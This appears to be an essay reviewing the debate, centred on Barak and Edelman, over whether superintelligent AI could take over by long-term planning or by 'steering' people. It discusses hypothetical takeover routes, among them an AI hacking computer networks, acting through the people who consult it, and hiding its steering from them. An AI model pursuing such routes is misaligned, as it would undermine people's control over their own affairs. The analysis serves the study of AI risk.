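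Stockfish, in turn, doesn't have to predict which mistake its opponent will make. It searches for moves that turn out well against the best replies, and if the opponent plays something worse, it searches again from the new position.

### The case that longer plans earn little

Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that elaborate strategies are much less useful outside games like chess. They reason that in a noisy world even a very sophisticated forecaster eventually does no better than a simple rule of thumb, at which point additional planning ability helps little.

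They classify goals by how people can check the work. Designing a bridge or writing a program is a short-term goal, because the design or code can be judged on its own merits. Raising a country's income over a generation is a long-term goal, because nobody can judge a strategy for it with confidence until the country has tried it. They expect AI's main advantage to be in short-term work, so an AI with long-term plans would be competing against a group of people with powerful short-term AI systems, rather than people on their own.

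Barak and Edelman compare two companies in a thought experiment. In one, a human chief executive takes advice from an AI, which might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The executive can understand the reason and check whether market share rises. In the other, an AI runs the company with a strategy that nobody can explain briefly, like a queen sacrifice in chess that works only because the player has an answer to every possible reply. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies would work in business.

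Long plans are also hard to learn by trial and error. Barak and Edelman point out that if each step may lead to a dead end, the chance of any useful feedback falls exponentially with the number of steps. With a 10% risk per step, a 20-step plan succeeds only 12% of the time. But steering can work where a fixed plan fails, because a planner who notices each dead end and can retry that step once will succeed 82% of the time.

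*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes a similar argument by the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who thinks that limits on prediction fundamentally limit intelligent decisions. But it also cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who give poker and warfare as examples of very uncertain activities that still reward skill. A gambler with a 52% chance of winning each of 1,000 equal bets can't predict any of them, but will finish ahead about nine times in ten.

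### Getting a bone from a dog

Barak and Edelman doubt that superior intelligence helps much with persuasion, and give the example of trying to convince a dog to part with a bone. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI will change the world but won't take it over*, one reader replies that people are clearly better at this than another dog would be, because they can distract the dog or offer it something it likes more.

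Other readers question the evidence from Swedish army tests, in which chief executives of large firms scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average man and doctors about 1.2. Barak and Edelman say that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. One reader replies that selecting executives for other qualities as well lowers their average intelligence. If companies hired the best one person in a thousand, judged by a mixture of qualities that had a correlation of only 0.25 with intelligence, their executives would average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, as the Swedish ones do. So the data suggest that intelligence plays a modest part, much as it did in the forecasting tournament.

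In the same Swedish data, executives' average scores rise with firm size, from 5.8 in firms with 10 to 24 employees to 6.7 in firms with at least 250. In the Alignment Forum's copy of the discussion *AI will change the world but won't take it over*, a participant cites *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, which found that ability rose steadily with the logarithms of company assets and executive pay, though the effect wasn't very large. All this evidence comes from within the human range of ability.

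A more basic objection to the argument from chaos is that wealth and technology can keep growing for a long time, whereas a chaotic system confined to a fixed range eventually loses all trace of where it started. Someone who can't foresee the next decade can still expect money, knowledge and allies to be useful. Barak answers that fairly simple rules best capture the predictable part of the future, so a more complex forecast adds little. That is a good answer about forecasting, where simple trends have been hard to beat. It is less convincing about action, because many people know that better technology will be valuable but few can invent it.

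An AI could also avoid long plans. One commenter suggests that it would choose short, simple plans where its advantage is greatest, such as breaking into computer networks. Barak and Edelman think people could use short-term AI to make their networks more secure. The outcome would then depend partly on whether those tools reliably did what people asked, which another commenter doubts. If they did, people might have an advantage because others would find them easier to trust.

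### What steering still requires

Steering replaces a long forecast with many short ones, so it still requires some ability to predict. An owner who builds a fence has to know roughly how high the dog can jump. If a dog could change direction faster than anyone could react, calling its name would be useless, though a leash would still help.

The owner also needs the power to act. Pet owners have it because they control the doors, the food and the money, which a stranger doesn't, however intelligent. A superintelligence that could only answer questions would have to act through the people who asked them, though that may give it considerable power. Another commenter on AI Impacts' essay points out that people could ask it for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

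Finally, feedback has to arrive in time to be useful. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reports a comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters and chess masters perform well, while intelligence analysts and parole officers perform badly. An analyst may never learn whether a judgement was right. A superintelligence could collect more feedback than people do, but if it tried to influence how today's infants will behave as adults, it would have to wait for them to grow up to see whether it had succeeded. It could adjust its approach before then only if it knew which early signs mattered.

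### People can notice the fence

People can resist control in ways that a dog can't. A dog may dig under a fence, but a person can also find out who built it, warn others and go to court. People can also make themselves harder to predict, for instance by tossing a coin to decide what to do, and they react to forecasts about themselves. To steer people, a superintelligence would therefore have to allow for their resistance or hide what it was doing.

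Resisting a more intelligent party's steering doesn't necessarily require equal intelligence. A commenter on AI Impacts' essay argues that people who respond faster can cancel that party's push, provided it hasn't disabled them first. The commenter also suggests that if the human mind is chaotic enough to need constant steering, a stay in the countryside might clear away the influence. Another commenter is less hopeful, observing that people already manipulate one another without superintelligence.

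People also have to want to resist being steered. An owner who needs the cat indoors usually opens a tin of food instead of chasing the cat, and a cat that has learned the food is meant to get it inside still comes in because it wants to eat.
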